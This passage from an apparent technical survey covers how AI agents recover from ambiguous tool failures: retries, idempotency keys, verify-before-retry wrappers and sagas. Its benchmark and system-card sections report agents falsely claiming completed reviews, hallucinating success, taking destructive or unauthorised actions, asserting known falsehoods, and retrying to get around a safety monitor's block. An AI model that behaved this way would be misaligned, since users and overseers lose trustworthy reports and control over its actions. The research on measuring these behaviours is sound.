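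Faulty data causes a similar problem. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Mistral-7B, for figures from company filings after altering those figures in the passages it read. Checking its answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the wrong ones, while checking them against the original passages caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained to reason step by step, the two checks caught 68% and 90%.

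Asking the model repeatedly did not help. With clean data, five answers from Mistral-7B agreed 55% of the time, and the most common answer was right half the time. With altered data, the answers agreed 59% of the time because they all came from the same wrong number, and the most common answer was never right.

If two checks miss errors independently, with probabilities m₁ and m₂, both miss an error with probability m₁ × m₂. The two checks on Mistral-7B missed 65% and 23% of errors, so if they were independent, together they would have missed 15% and caught 85%. They caught 77%, because the check against the altered passage found no errors that the other had missed.

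The experiment used only 60 questions for Mistral-7B and 40 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The better check was also given a passage known to be correct, so its detection rates are upper limits. An agent often has no such source. For the timed-out charge, asking a second copy of the model to read the error message only rechecks the same evidence. Querying the billing service gives new evidence, but two queries to a lagging list within a minute can both return "not found" because the list has not yet updated.

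Agents also tend to miss faults that look normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In 68% of runs in another study it cites, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. An agent's claim that it checked something is therefore weak evidence that it did.

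### One decision after a timeout

RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues, tests only the decision that this view would leave to the model. In each task, a request has timed out, a query has returned "not found", and the agent must choose one action. The tasks are to start an automated software workflow, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment.

The benchmark's rule for a justified retry can be written exactly. Let a be the proposed retry, o what the agent has observed and c the tool contract. W(o, c) is the set of hidden states of the world that fit both. Then:

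AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)

ProtectedReplay holds if a valid idempotency key protects the retry. Without that protection, a retry is justified only if the first attempt has ended for good (Terminal) and left no effect (EffectFree) in every possible state. A retry is therefore unjustified if any possible state would lead to a duplicate, however unlikely that state is.

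The table shows how many times the action takes effect in each of the three hidden states that fit a "not found":

| Agent's decision | First attempt failed for good | First attempt still running | First attempt worked but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
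| Declare the task finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key works in all three states. Declaring the task finished has the same effects as leaving it unresolved, but it falsely reports success if the first attempt failed.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions. In the first 480, the prompt explained the contract in full, including that "not found" could be out of date and that the service would recognise the original key. It also gave the agent that key. Three of the four versions of the prompt added a second key that offered no protection, each with a different description. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key in 40 of 40 decisions under every version. GPT-5.6 Luna did not:

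| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Retried without justification | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Luna made another 480 decisions with new phrasings of the prompt. It reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the extra key some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. All of its unjustified retries used the invalid key.

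The word "recovery" may have misled Luna about the key's purpose, so Luna may not have been reacting only to style. That explanation does not work for the "unrelated" key, which was labeled as not being a recommendation. Luna still passed up a safe retry in 18 of 40 decisions with that key.

The last 768 decisions tested whether the order of the options mattered. The prompt offered no key and did not explain what "not found" could mean. Terra retried in 80% of decisions when "retry" was listed first and in 98% when it was not. GPT-5.4 retried in 57% and 82%, respectively. By the strict rule, all these retries were unjustified, but Liu and colleagues do not count them as errors because the prompt left the guarantees unclear.

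All the main tests switched off the models' reasoning and allowed only short answers, so the models might do better in normal use. They might also do worse over a longer task. In a separate test, Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved, which was the cautious choice. But in Li's tests, where an agent could make up to 40 tool calls, Sol duplicated most late-committing actions.

### Training a model to recover

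If current models handle failures badly, developers can train them to do better. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of agents using tools and inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed replies. GPT-5 then wrote a suitable recovery for each. The researchers trained several open models on the resulting set of more than 50,000 examples. The training objective was L = L_SFT + λL_rec, where L_SFT is the usual error in predicting the text, L_rec is the same error measured only on the recovery steps, and λ sets how much extra weight those steps get. In use, the system also matches each new failure to one of about 55 stored examples and applies that example's recovery action.

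On the main test, Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.8% of failures before training and 89.7% with the full system. Its hallucinated successes fell from 71 to about 17 per 100 failures, which raised its score on the researchers' measure, 1 − (hallucinated successes ÷ total failures), from 29.0% to 82.6%.

Without the stored examples, the trained Gemma model recovered from fewer failures, 61.4%. A comparison method that lacked PALADIN's training but could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time reached 76.3%, so good instructions at the moment of failure may matter as much as training. The paper also reports strong results on kinds of failure absent from the stored examples, but its figures for Llama-3.1-8B match those from the main test, so it is unclear how much they add.

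PALADIN has a more serious limitation for agents that move money. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, and none of the four measures counts duplicate side effects. If an agent sent the $40 charge again and received a success reply, PALADIN could count that as a successful recovery. Training on these scores could reduce hallucinated success while increasing double charges.

Luo and colleagues trained models on checking more directly. A small model produced a solution, and a stronger one then checked and repaired it. The small model was trained only on the stronger model's part of runs that passed the final test. Success on the command-line tasks rose by an average of 12.7 points across three models, compared with 5.6 points when they learned to copy the stronger model's work from start to finish. This suggests that models learn to check better when they practise on errors they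 would make themselves. However, some of the gain came from better first solutions, and these tasks did not involve ambiguous outcomes either.

### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares Astra with the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in simulated workplace applications. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tests, Terra and Luna in 2.4%, and Astra in none. When the models also received OpenAI's confirmation policy, which sets out when to ask the user first, none of the four took a destructive action.

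Unauthorised transactions were more common. Sol made them in 38.0% of tests without the policy and 7.4% with it, while Astra made them in 6.8% and 4.3%. Across all types of harmful outcome, the policy reduced Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's rate was only 3.4% without it. Switching to the better model therefore reduced harmful outcomes more than adding the policy did, as this view would predict.

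Astra also made fewer false reports. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading claims about what a model had done or checked, Sol misled users four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. OpenAI tested what happens after a second model blocks a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

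In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Serious actions include deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged less serious problems, which include exaggerated claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

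Anthropic's reports are less consistent with steady improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to bypass restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but also "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

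Those results show that newer models are often more careful, though not in every respect. The results are only indirect evidence about the timed-out charge, because a model can avoid deleting files, respect a block and disclose a broken tool, yet still misjudge a "not found" result.

### The objection from wording

The main objection to relying on the model is that details that should not matter can change its behaviour. Luna had the same contract and the same valid key throughout, but changing the label on an irrelevant key reduced its safe retries from 39 to 10 out of 40. Developers do not control every tool description and log entry that an agent reads, so they cannot test every wording in advance.

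The best reply is that the label did not shift the decisions of the stronger models in the same experiment. Sol and Terra each made 160 decisions under the four versions without an error. This is good evidence that not all language models are sensitive to this kind of label, but it doesn't guarantee that these two will never make a mistake. Even if each decision is independent, 160 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent with 20 ambiguous charges a month would have nearly a one-in-three chance of making at least one wrong decision each month.

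The reply also covers only one kind of wording. Terra ignored the misleading labels when the prompt stated the contract and supplied a valid key. When the prompt did neither, moving "retry" to the top of the list changed Terra's retry rate by about 17 points. Many real tools have incomplete descriptions, so the second test may be closer to everyday use.

Even in the favourable test, the service prevented the duplicates by recognising the original key. The model only had to choose that key over another, and a harness could have attached it automatically.

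## Second view: the software around the model should check before any retry

Some engineers would move the whole decision about a retry from the model to the harness. When the $40 charge times out, the harness checks whether the payment went through and blocks any repeat until it has established that a repeat is safe.

This view is attractive because a rule in code applies to every call, even when a key has a misleading label. Developers can test the rule separately and keep it when they switch models. The rule can also protect calls to a service they do not control, because it uses only the queries that the service already offers. The code can be short. Li's guard, which checks writes and attaches keys, took fewer than 200 lines.

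Web software has long had a similar rule. An internet standards draft by Nottingham quotes the HTTP specification of the time, which forbids a proxy (a program that passes requests along) from automatically retrying a non-idempotent request. Agent frameworks often retry more freely. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) describe a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times. They surveyed such features in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

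### Sorting errors before a retry

The harness first has to work out what kind of error it has received. Woo and colleagues sort errors by the right next step, which may be to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. They give no advice on errors with no single right response, such as a missing file. For calls with side effects, the harness also needs a class for ambiguous outcomes. Applied to the $40 charge, the classes look like this:

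| Class of error | Example | What the harness may do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | The service refuses the charge because it has received too many requests | Wait, then send the same charge |
| Faulty request | The service rejects the charge because a field has a new name | Correct the request, then send it |
| Permanent refusal | The agent lacks permission to charge this customer | Stop and tell the user |
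| Ambiguous outcome | Timeout or general server failure | Find out what happened, or repeat with the original key |

Standard error codes help sort errors by whether a retry is appropriate. The *gRPC status codes* page in the documentation for YDB, a database, marks "resource exhausted" as retryable after a long wait, "permission denied" as not retryable and "deadline exceeded" as conditionally retryable. According to Google Cloud's *Bigtable Status Codes*, an operation that returns "deadline exceeded" may still have succeeded, as can happen with other timeouts.

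Tools that return only free text are harder to handle. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that recognise common error messages and add a sentence of advice for the model. They tried the rules on unfamiliar messages from ToolMaze, a benchmark with both visible and hidden faults, introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026). The rules gave correct advice for 29.8% of the visible errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest, so about 12% of the advice they gave was wrong.

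Even this partial coverage raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Software that was given the exact type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. This suggests that the code that runs the tool should label the error where it can, because it has information that the error message leaves out.

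Sorting can also prevent hallucinated success. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the added advice, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five.

Woo and colleagues treat a dropped connection as a passing fault and tell the model that a retry should succeed. That advice could be dangerous for a payment, because the first charge may already have gone through. They tested only read-only and benchmark tools, and they recommend restricting the advice to calls that are safe to repeat. In Li's main experiment, clear errors led to duplicate actions in only 0.4% of runs, so the harness is most useful when the outcome is ambiguous.

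### The verify-before-retry wrapper

Mansoor and colleagues propose a wrapper, a piece of code placed around each tool call, to handle ambiguous outcomes. For every action, a developer writes a postcondition, which is a test of the world after the action. It is written C(S′) and equals 1 only if every expected effect is in place. A read-only verifier runs this test and answers true, false or unknown. The algorithm then works as follows:

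1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. Read the reply. If it reports success, return success. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait and then run the verifier.
4. If the verifier answers "true", return success without a retry.
5. If it answers "unknown", go back to step 2 without repeating the action.
6. If it answers "false", send the action again with the same key, then go back to step 2.
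7. Once the allowed number of rounds, N, is used up, return failure.

This order prevents a duplicate when the charge went through and only the reply was lost, provided the verifier can detect the charge. But the algorithm as printed has three weaknesses.

The wrapper runs the verifier only after an ambiguous reply. If the service does half the work and replies "success", the wrapper passes that reply on unchecked, even though partial success is one of the faults it is meant to handle.

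The wrapper also changes "unknown" to "failure" when the rounds run out. Because it hides the ambiguity from the model, the model may conclude that the charge definitely failed and request it again.

The experiment allowed one retry (N = 1). With that setting, the printed loop ends right after the retry without reading the reply, so the wrapper would return failure even if the retry worked. The code used in the experiment may differ, but anyone who copies the printed version should run the verifier after success replies and after the last retry, and should let the wrapper return "unknown".

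### Why checking that a record exists is not enough

One of the paper's two test tasks shows how much depends on the postcondition. The agent must update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as RECORDED. Suppose the invoice is number 1042, for $40, and the call times out. The table compares three possible tests:

| What the call left behind | Does a row exist? | Is there a row with the right number and amount? | Is the matching record also marked RECORDED? |
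|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False | False | False |
| Row 1042 with no amount | True | False | False |
| Row 1042 with $40, but no record | True | True | False |
| Row 1042 with $40 and a record marked RECORDED | True | True | True |

The existence test passes two unfinished invoices. The wrapper would return success in both cases, so the harness itself would cause a hallucinated success each time. The test in the third column, which Mansoor and colleagues give as their postcondition for the task, also passes an unfinished invoice because it omits the record that the task requires.

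None of the three tests can detect a duplicate, because two identical rows for $40 would pass them all. A test has to require exactly one row to catch a duplicate.

Even when a check correctly returns "false", the harness shouldn't always repeat the whole action. If the row exists and only the record is missing, a full repeat may create a second row. The harness should carry out only the missing step, unless the service can use the key to resume where it stopped.

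Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot work out a postcondition from the tool call alone, so developers have to write one for each kind of action. They suggest that a language model could judge messy data, but this would bring back the errors the harness was supposed to avoid.

Some systems apply postconditions to the tool's reply instead. In *ToolGate* (2026), the harness tests the result a tool returns and, if the test fails, tries another suitable tool. This can catch a malformed search result. But if the reply to a charge is lost, the harness has no result to test, and trying a second payment tool could charge the customer twice.

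### What the 300 runs found

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulated environment. Besides the invoice task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The chance of a timeout after the request had gone out was 5%, 20% and 35% at the three fault levels. Delayed visibility, partial success and conflicting updates also became more common with each level. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

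| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Task success, baseline | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

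Overall, duplicates occurred in 74 of 150 baseline runs and 18 of 150 runs with the wrapper. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The paper describes the reduction as significant in every setting, but its p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The success figures include runs that repeated an action. At the high fault level, the wrapper succeeded in every run of the customer task, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate.

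The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the wrapper helps a model that would check anyway. Li found that a similar wrapper made little difference for the strongest models.

A smaller comparison on the customer task tried to separate the effect of checking from that of retrying. It used a different set-up, so its figures are not comparable with those above:

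- The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%.
- Checking without any retry by the wrapper raised success to 80% and cut duplicates to 20%.
- Checking first and retrying if necessary gave 72% and 28%.

Most of the benefit therefore came from checking, and adding retries may have made the results slightly worse. Duplicates occurred even when the wrapper never retried, probably because the model called the tool again after the wrapper reported failure. If so, a harness has to recognise repeats across separate calls by the model as well as within one call.

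### An idempotency key built from a hash and a clock

Recognising such repeats is the job of the idempotency key. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the time period the request falls in. A hash turns its inputs into a short string, and the same inputs always give the same string, so the harness can rebuild the key from the request without having stored it.

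This works only while every input stays the same. Suppose the buckets are five minutes long and the agent first sends the $40 charge at 12:04:50. If the model repeats the call at 12:05:20, the request falls in the next bucket and gets a new key, so the service treats it as a second charge. Retries inside one wrapped call avoid this because they reuse the first key. A duplicate charge can happen when the harness recomputes the key, either for a new call by the model or after a restart.

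If requests start at random times, a repeat d seconds later falls in a different w-second bucket with probability d/w, for d ≤ w. With five-minute buckets, that is 10% after 30 seconds and 30% after 90 seconds. The key also changes if the model words the invoice description differently or if another agent takes over the task.

The opposite error is to merge two charges that the customer intended. Suppose a customer orders two identical $40 tickets, and the agent sends both charges within one bucket. Both get the same key, so the service carries out only the first and returns its saved success reply for the second. The agent then counts $80 as collected when the customer has paid $40. A longer bucket makes accidental duplicates less likely but these mergers more likely. No length solves both problems, because the hash doesn't show whether the customer wanted one charge or two.

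Amazon faced this ambiguity with requests for virtual servers, since a customer may really want two identical ones. The company prefers the caller to supply a unique identifier for each intended operation, according to a passage from an Amazon article saved by readers on the annotation site Hypothesis. AWS also offers developers a tool that builds keys by hashing the request, and lets them choose which parts to include. For the $40 charge, it would make sense to include the invoice number and leave out the time of the request.

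A harness can avoid both errors by creating one key for each intended charge and saving it before sending the request. It also needs a rule for crashes that happen before it records the result. In AWS's durable execution service, an interrupted step runs again by default, so its code must be safe to repeat. Developers can instead have the service mark the step as interrupted and raise an error. Even then, a separate retry rule can run the step again, so developers also need to turn off retries for any charge without a key.

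### What the harness must know before it acts

Even a well-written postcondition can mislead if the harness does not know how far to trust the data it reads. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, set out what it needs to know about each service:

| Property of the service | What the harness must know about the $40 charge |
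|---|---|
| Query authority | Whether a lookup is a reliable source, and whether it shows the current account or the history of this request |
| Visibility delay | How long a completed charge can stay missing from the lookup |
| Commit bound | The latest time at which a request already sent can still take effect |
| Finality | Whether a reply means that the charge is settled or only that the service received it |
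| Key validity | How long the service will recognise the original key |

The harness keeps a set, B, of every state of the world that fits what it has seen. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the set:

B_new = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows if the harness takes action a in state s, and obs(s, a) is what it would observe. The harness rules out states that would have produced a different observation. As in Liu and colleagues' retry rule, it permits an action only if the action would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate charge, in any remaining state. It uses probabilities only to choose among permitted actions.

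Suppose the agent sends a charge at 12:00:00 without an idempotency key. The service guarantees that a charge takes effect within 90 seconds or not at all, and its lookup lags by up to 120 seconds. At 12:01:00, the lookup shows no charge. The charge may still be processing, or it may have gone through but not yet appear in the lookup, so the harness blocks a retry. By 12:03:30, both delays have passed. If the lookup still shows no charge, the first attempt must have failed, and the harness can send the charge again. With a valid idempotency key, the harness could have retried immediately.

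The harness applies the same standard to success. It certifies a task as complete only if every remaining state meets the goal and will still meet it after all pending actions take effect. If it cannot establish this, it can hand the case to a person, but it does not count the handoff as completion.

Zhu and colleagues first tested five decision methods without a language model, on 37 cases drawn from 20 invented workflows. Stopping at once completed two cases. Two sets of fixed rules, a method that looked one step ahead and a planner that looked up to six steps ahead each completed 28. None caused a new violation, because all five used the same safety check. Elaborate planning added almost nothing in these cases. Compared with one set of rules, the planner saved four of 192 units of simulated fees, but it took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, while the rules took 0.14.

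In two further cases, the active methods met the goal by the deadline but could not certify that they had. In one of them, the service offered no query that could prove the action had worked. A harness this cautious will sometimes mark finished work as unresolved.

The second test used two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 cases each. The models proposed actions, and the harness blocked unsafe ones. In one version they saw only the evidence, and in the other they also saw the planner's recommended next step:

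| | Evidence only | With the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified completions, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The first column shows why a check in code is useful. These models often proposed unsafe actions and claimed success without adequate evidence, and the harness rejected both. However, the models worked under tight limits of eight proposals per case and 96 tokens per answer.

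The gain from advice is harder to interpret. Simple rules had matched the planner in the first test, so advice based on those rules might have helped just as much, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The planner also had far more information than a real harness would. It received a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays and the results of future retries. The only missing information was which behavior would occur.

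The harness needs a query it can trust and, for a charge without a key, a known limit on how late the charge can take effect, as Li's proof implies. These requirements weaken the claim that a harness can work without the service's cooperation.

### Self-healing orchestrators

Other systems try to make the harness handle every kind of failure, from outdated documents to badly formed requests. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that detects a failure, infers its cause, chooses a matching remedy within a fixed budget and verifies the result. It might repair a rejected request or fetch a newer document.

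On 100 simulated tasks with injected faults, this system succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for plain retries and 93.8% for replanning from the start. Its lead was larger when only one recovery attempt was allowed, with success rates of 94.0% for the system, 85.3% for plain retries and 88.2% for replanning. In runs with faults, removing the step that infers the cause of a failure lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, which supports sorting errors before acting on them.

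The system also had no undetected errors when tools returned plausible wrong answers, whereas without its verifier, errors went undetected in 17.6% of runs. But the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria, which a harness in ordinary use would not have. A smaller test with a live model choosing the tools could not show which of the three methods was best, because all three succeeded in all 30 of their runs.

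These results are weak evidence about duplicate charges because the tools mostly looked up information or did calculations. When a call times out, the system first retries after a delay or switches to an equivalent tool. Both are reasonable for a stock lookup, but either could duplicate the $40 charge, and a second payment service would not recognise the first one's idempotency key. For purchases and other irreversible actions, Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger verification, idempotency checks and possibly human confirmation.

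## Third view: tools should make repeated actions harmless

A harness that checks before it retries must account for how far the lookup lags and how late a charge can still take effect. On a third view, a well-built service makes this unnecessary. If the billing service carries out a given $40 charge only once, however many times the request arrives, the agent can resend the request right after a timeout without finding out what happened to the first attempt.

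An operation f is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s. A charge with an idempotency key is idempotent because the state includes the list of used keys. Li proves that keys can prevent duplicates in cases where looking up the charge cannot.

### What a key contract has to promise

Suppose the agent must charge $40 for invoice 1042. With a complete contract, the charge works as follows:

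1. The harness creates a key for this charge and saves it, together with the full request, before sending anything.
2. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service makes the charge and stores the key with the reply.
3. If the key is already on record, the service compares the new request with the first one.
4. If the two match, the service returns the result without charging again. If they differ, it returns an error.

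The client has to create the key, since only the client has information about how many charges the customer wants. Stripe suggests a random string or a key derived from an existing object, such as a shopping cart's ID. A random key is lost in a crash unless the harness has saved it. A derived key has to identify the intended charge, not just the order. If a customer pays invoice 1042 in two instalments of $20 and both requests carry the key "1042", the service treats the second as a repeat and never collects the second $20. Another reason to leave the time out of a key, according to AWS, is that clocks differ between machines.

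The comparison in step 3 catches keys that a client reuses by mistake. Stripe returns an error if the details have changed. So does EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*. An agent can trigger this error because its model may word the invoice description differently on the second attempt. The error is harmless, but an agent that responds by making a new key may charge the customer twice. It is safer for the harness to resend the saved request unchanged. If the details need to change, Stripe tells developers to use a new key only after establishing that the original request did not succeed and is no longer running. If the original is still running, the client should wait and repeat the request with the same key.

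Services differ in what they return on a repeat. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer contract that fixes some weaknesses of the older one:

| | Older contract (v1) | Newer contract (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which a repeat counts as a repeat | 24 hours | 30 days |
| First request succeeded | Returns the saved reply | Makes no new changes and returns an updated reply |
| First request failed after it started | Returns the saved error | Carries out the failed work and returns a new reply |
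| Requests that accept keys | POST, which creates or updates objects | POST and DELETE |

Under the newer contract, repeating a failed request can complete the charge, whereas the older contract would only return the saved error. If the charge can no longer be completed, Stripe returns an error with the reason. The older contract does help agents by marking each saved reply with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, so an agent that reads the header knows that its second request did not cause a second charge.

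AWS advises developers to keep the stored key consistent with the changes it covers, for example by saving both in a single database transaction. If a service made the charge and crashed before storing the key, a repeat would charge the customer again. If it stored the key first and crashed before the charge, it might treat an unpaid invoice as settled. AWS also tells developers to pass the key to every other service that theirs calls. Otherwise, the billing service could recognise a repeat while the card processor does not.

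### Three ways a key fails

In each of these cases, the first charge goes through, the reply is lost and the agent tries again:

| Failure | First request | Second request | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key on the first attempt | No key | Key A | $80 |
| Fresh key on the retry | Key A | Key B | $80 |
| Expired key | Key A | Key A, after the service has deleted it | $80 |

A harness that adds a key only when something goes wrong makes the first mistake. The original request had no key, so the service has no record of key A and treats the second request as new.

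Generating keys automatically makes it less likely that a request has no key, but more likely that a retry gets a new one. Under its newer contract, Stripe generates a key for any request that arrives without one, and AWS documents a similar random default for *clientToken*. A retry sent as a separate request would presumably get a different random key, so neither default would link it to the original. The keys that Stripe's client libraries create cover only the library's own retries, so Stripe tells developers to save a key themselves if their program retries across separate library calls or restarts.

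A key can expire before an agent retries. For example, an agent might time out on Friday, pause for a person's approval and resume on Monday, when a 24-hour key is no longer valid. If a service keeps keys for K hours and a request can take up to δ hours to reach it, the last safe time to resend is K − δ hours after the first request. With K = 24 and δ = 2, that is 22 hours. Test environments can have different limits. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024) gives a default of 24 hours for live payments but 120 seconds in the company's test environment. A developer who tests a retry there after three minutes would see a duplicate that the live system would have prevented.

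A key may also work only in a particular location. AWS limits some EC2 keys to one geographic region and others to a single zone within a region. If an agent's request for a server times out in one region and the agent retries it with the same key in another, it can end up paying for two servers.

Even an operation that is idempotent without a key, such as marking an invoice as paid, is harmless to repeat only if nothing else has changed in between. Suppose an agent marks an invoice as paid, a colleague marks it as refunded, and the agent's delayed retry then marks it as paid again, undoing the colleague's change. A key would have prevented this if the service had answered the retry with its saved reply instead of applying the update again.

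### Undoing a task that fails halfway

Keys make each step of a task safe to repeat, but they do not help if a later step fails permanently. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a trip and books the flight, then finds that the hotel is full. It now has to cancel the flight and refund the customer.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method called a saga, in which each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that reverses its effect. If step k fails after T₁ to Tₖ₋₁ have run, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cₖ₋₁ to C₁. Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to groups of language model agents and pairs every operation with a compensating one.

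Timeouts complicate sagas because they leave it unclear which steps took effect. If the hotel booking timed out, there may be nothing to cancel yet, and the booking may then go through after the cancellation. A compensating step can time out as well, and repeating a refund without an idempotency key may pay the customer back twice. A saga therefore still needs idempotency keys, both for its steps and for their reversals.

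Three other systems for agents handle reversal differently. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the agent act first and give a person a way to undo the result. They argue that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can check a proposed action or a piece of code. Developers can supply an undo for each action, or the model can write one. The system records whether each undo worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". Even one mistake could be unacceptable for a large payment. Protection is firmer for files and databases, because GoEX can keep old versions of files in the version-control system Git and hold a database transaction open until the user confirms or cancels it.

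Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them. A refundable hotel booking goes through at once, and the system cancels it if the task fails. An email waits until the rest of the task has succeeded. Atomix also prevents agents that work on the same booking from overwriting each other. It gives every transaction T a position e(T) in a common order, and T can become final only if

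frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

The frontier of a resource is the point in that order before which all work on it has finished. The software that coordinates the agents moves the frontier forward, so the guarantee depends on that software tracking all unfinished work. It could miss a charge that timed out but is still in a provider's queue.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by holding all the agent's external actions in an outbox until the task is finished. Meanwhile, the agent changes only a private copy of its files. Cordon then checks the whole sequence of steps and either releases everything or discards it. This can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel.

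| System | When an external action takes place | What happens if the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | As each step runs | Compensating steps reverse the earlier ones |
| GoEX | Immediately, except in database transactions awaiting confirmation | A person triggers an undo, if one exists |
| Atomix | Immediately if reversible, at the end if not | The system reverses completed actions and discards waiting ones |
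| Cordon | After a check of the whole task | The system discards local changes and waiting actions |

### What no system can take back

None of these systems can recall an email after it is sent. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting permissions, for example letting an agent read email but not send it. Atomix and Cordon hold the email back, which works only if the failure shows up before they release it.

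Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much difference holding back makes. They had a workflow send emails to a real mail endpoint and made the task fail in five ways, such as a tool failure or a timeout, 100 times each:

| Method | Emails that should not have gone out but did, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating steps | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating | 200 |
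| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking everything. Two older methods also stopped every email that should not have gone out, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The mislabelled version shows that Atomix depends heavily on an accurate description of each tool.

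On recovery alone, Atomix had no clear advantage over the best alternative. When 30% of tool calls failed in simulated customer service tasks, Atomix finished 17 of 30 cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint. The other methods finished at most 7% of tasks cleanly.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a hidden risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five only afterwards. But the researchers designed the workflows around risks that existing defences detect only in part, and they measured policy breaches, not duplicate actions.

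Delaying an action also delays the problem of an ambiguous outcome until the action is released. If Cordon sends the email and crashes before it learns the result, it resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for review. When a task contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. The tools would have to support a joint commit, in which both actions take effect or neither does, and ordinary mail servers and web services do not.

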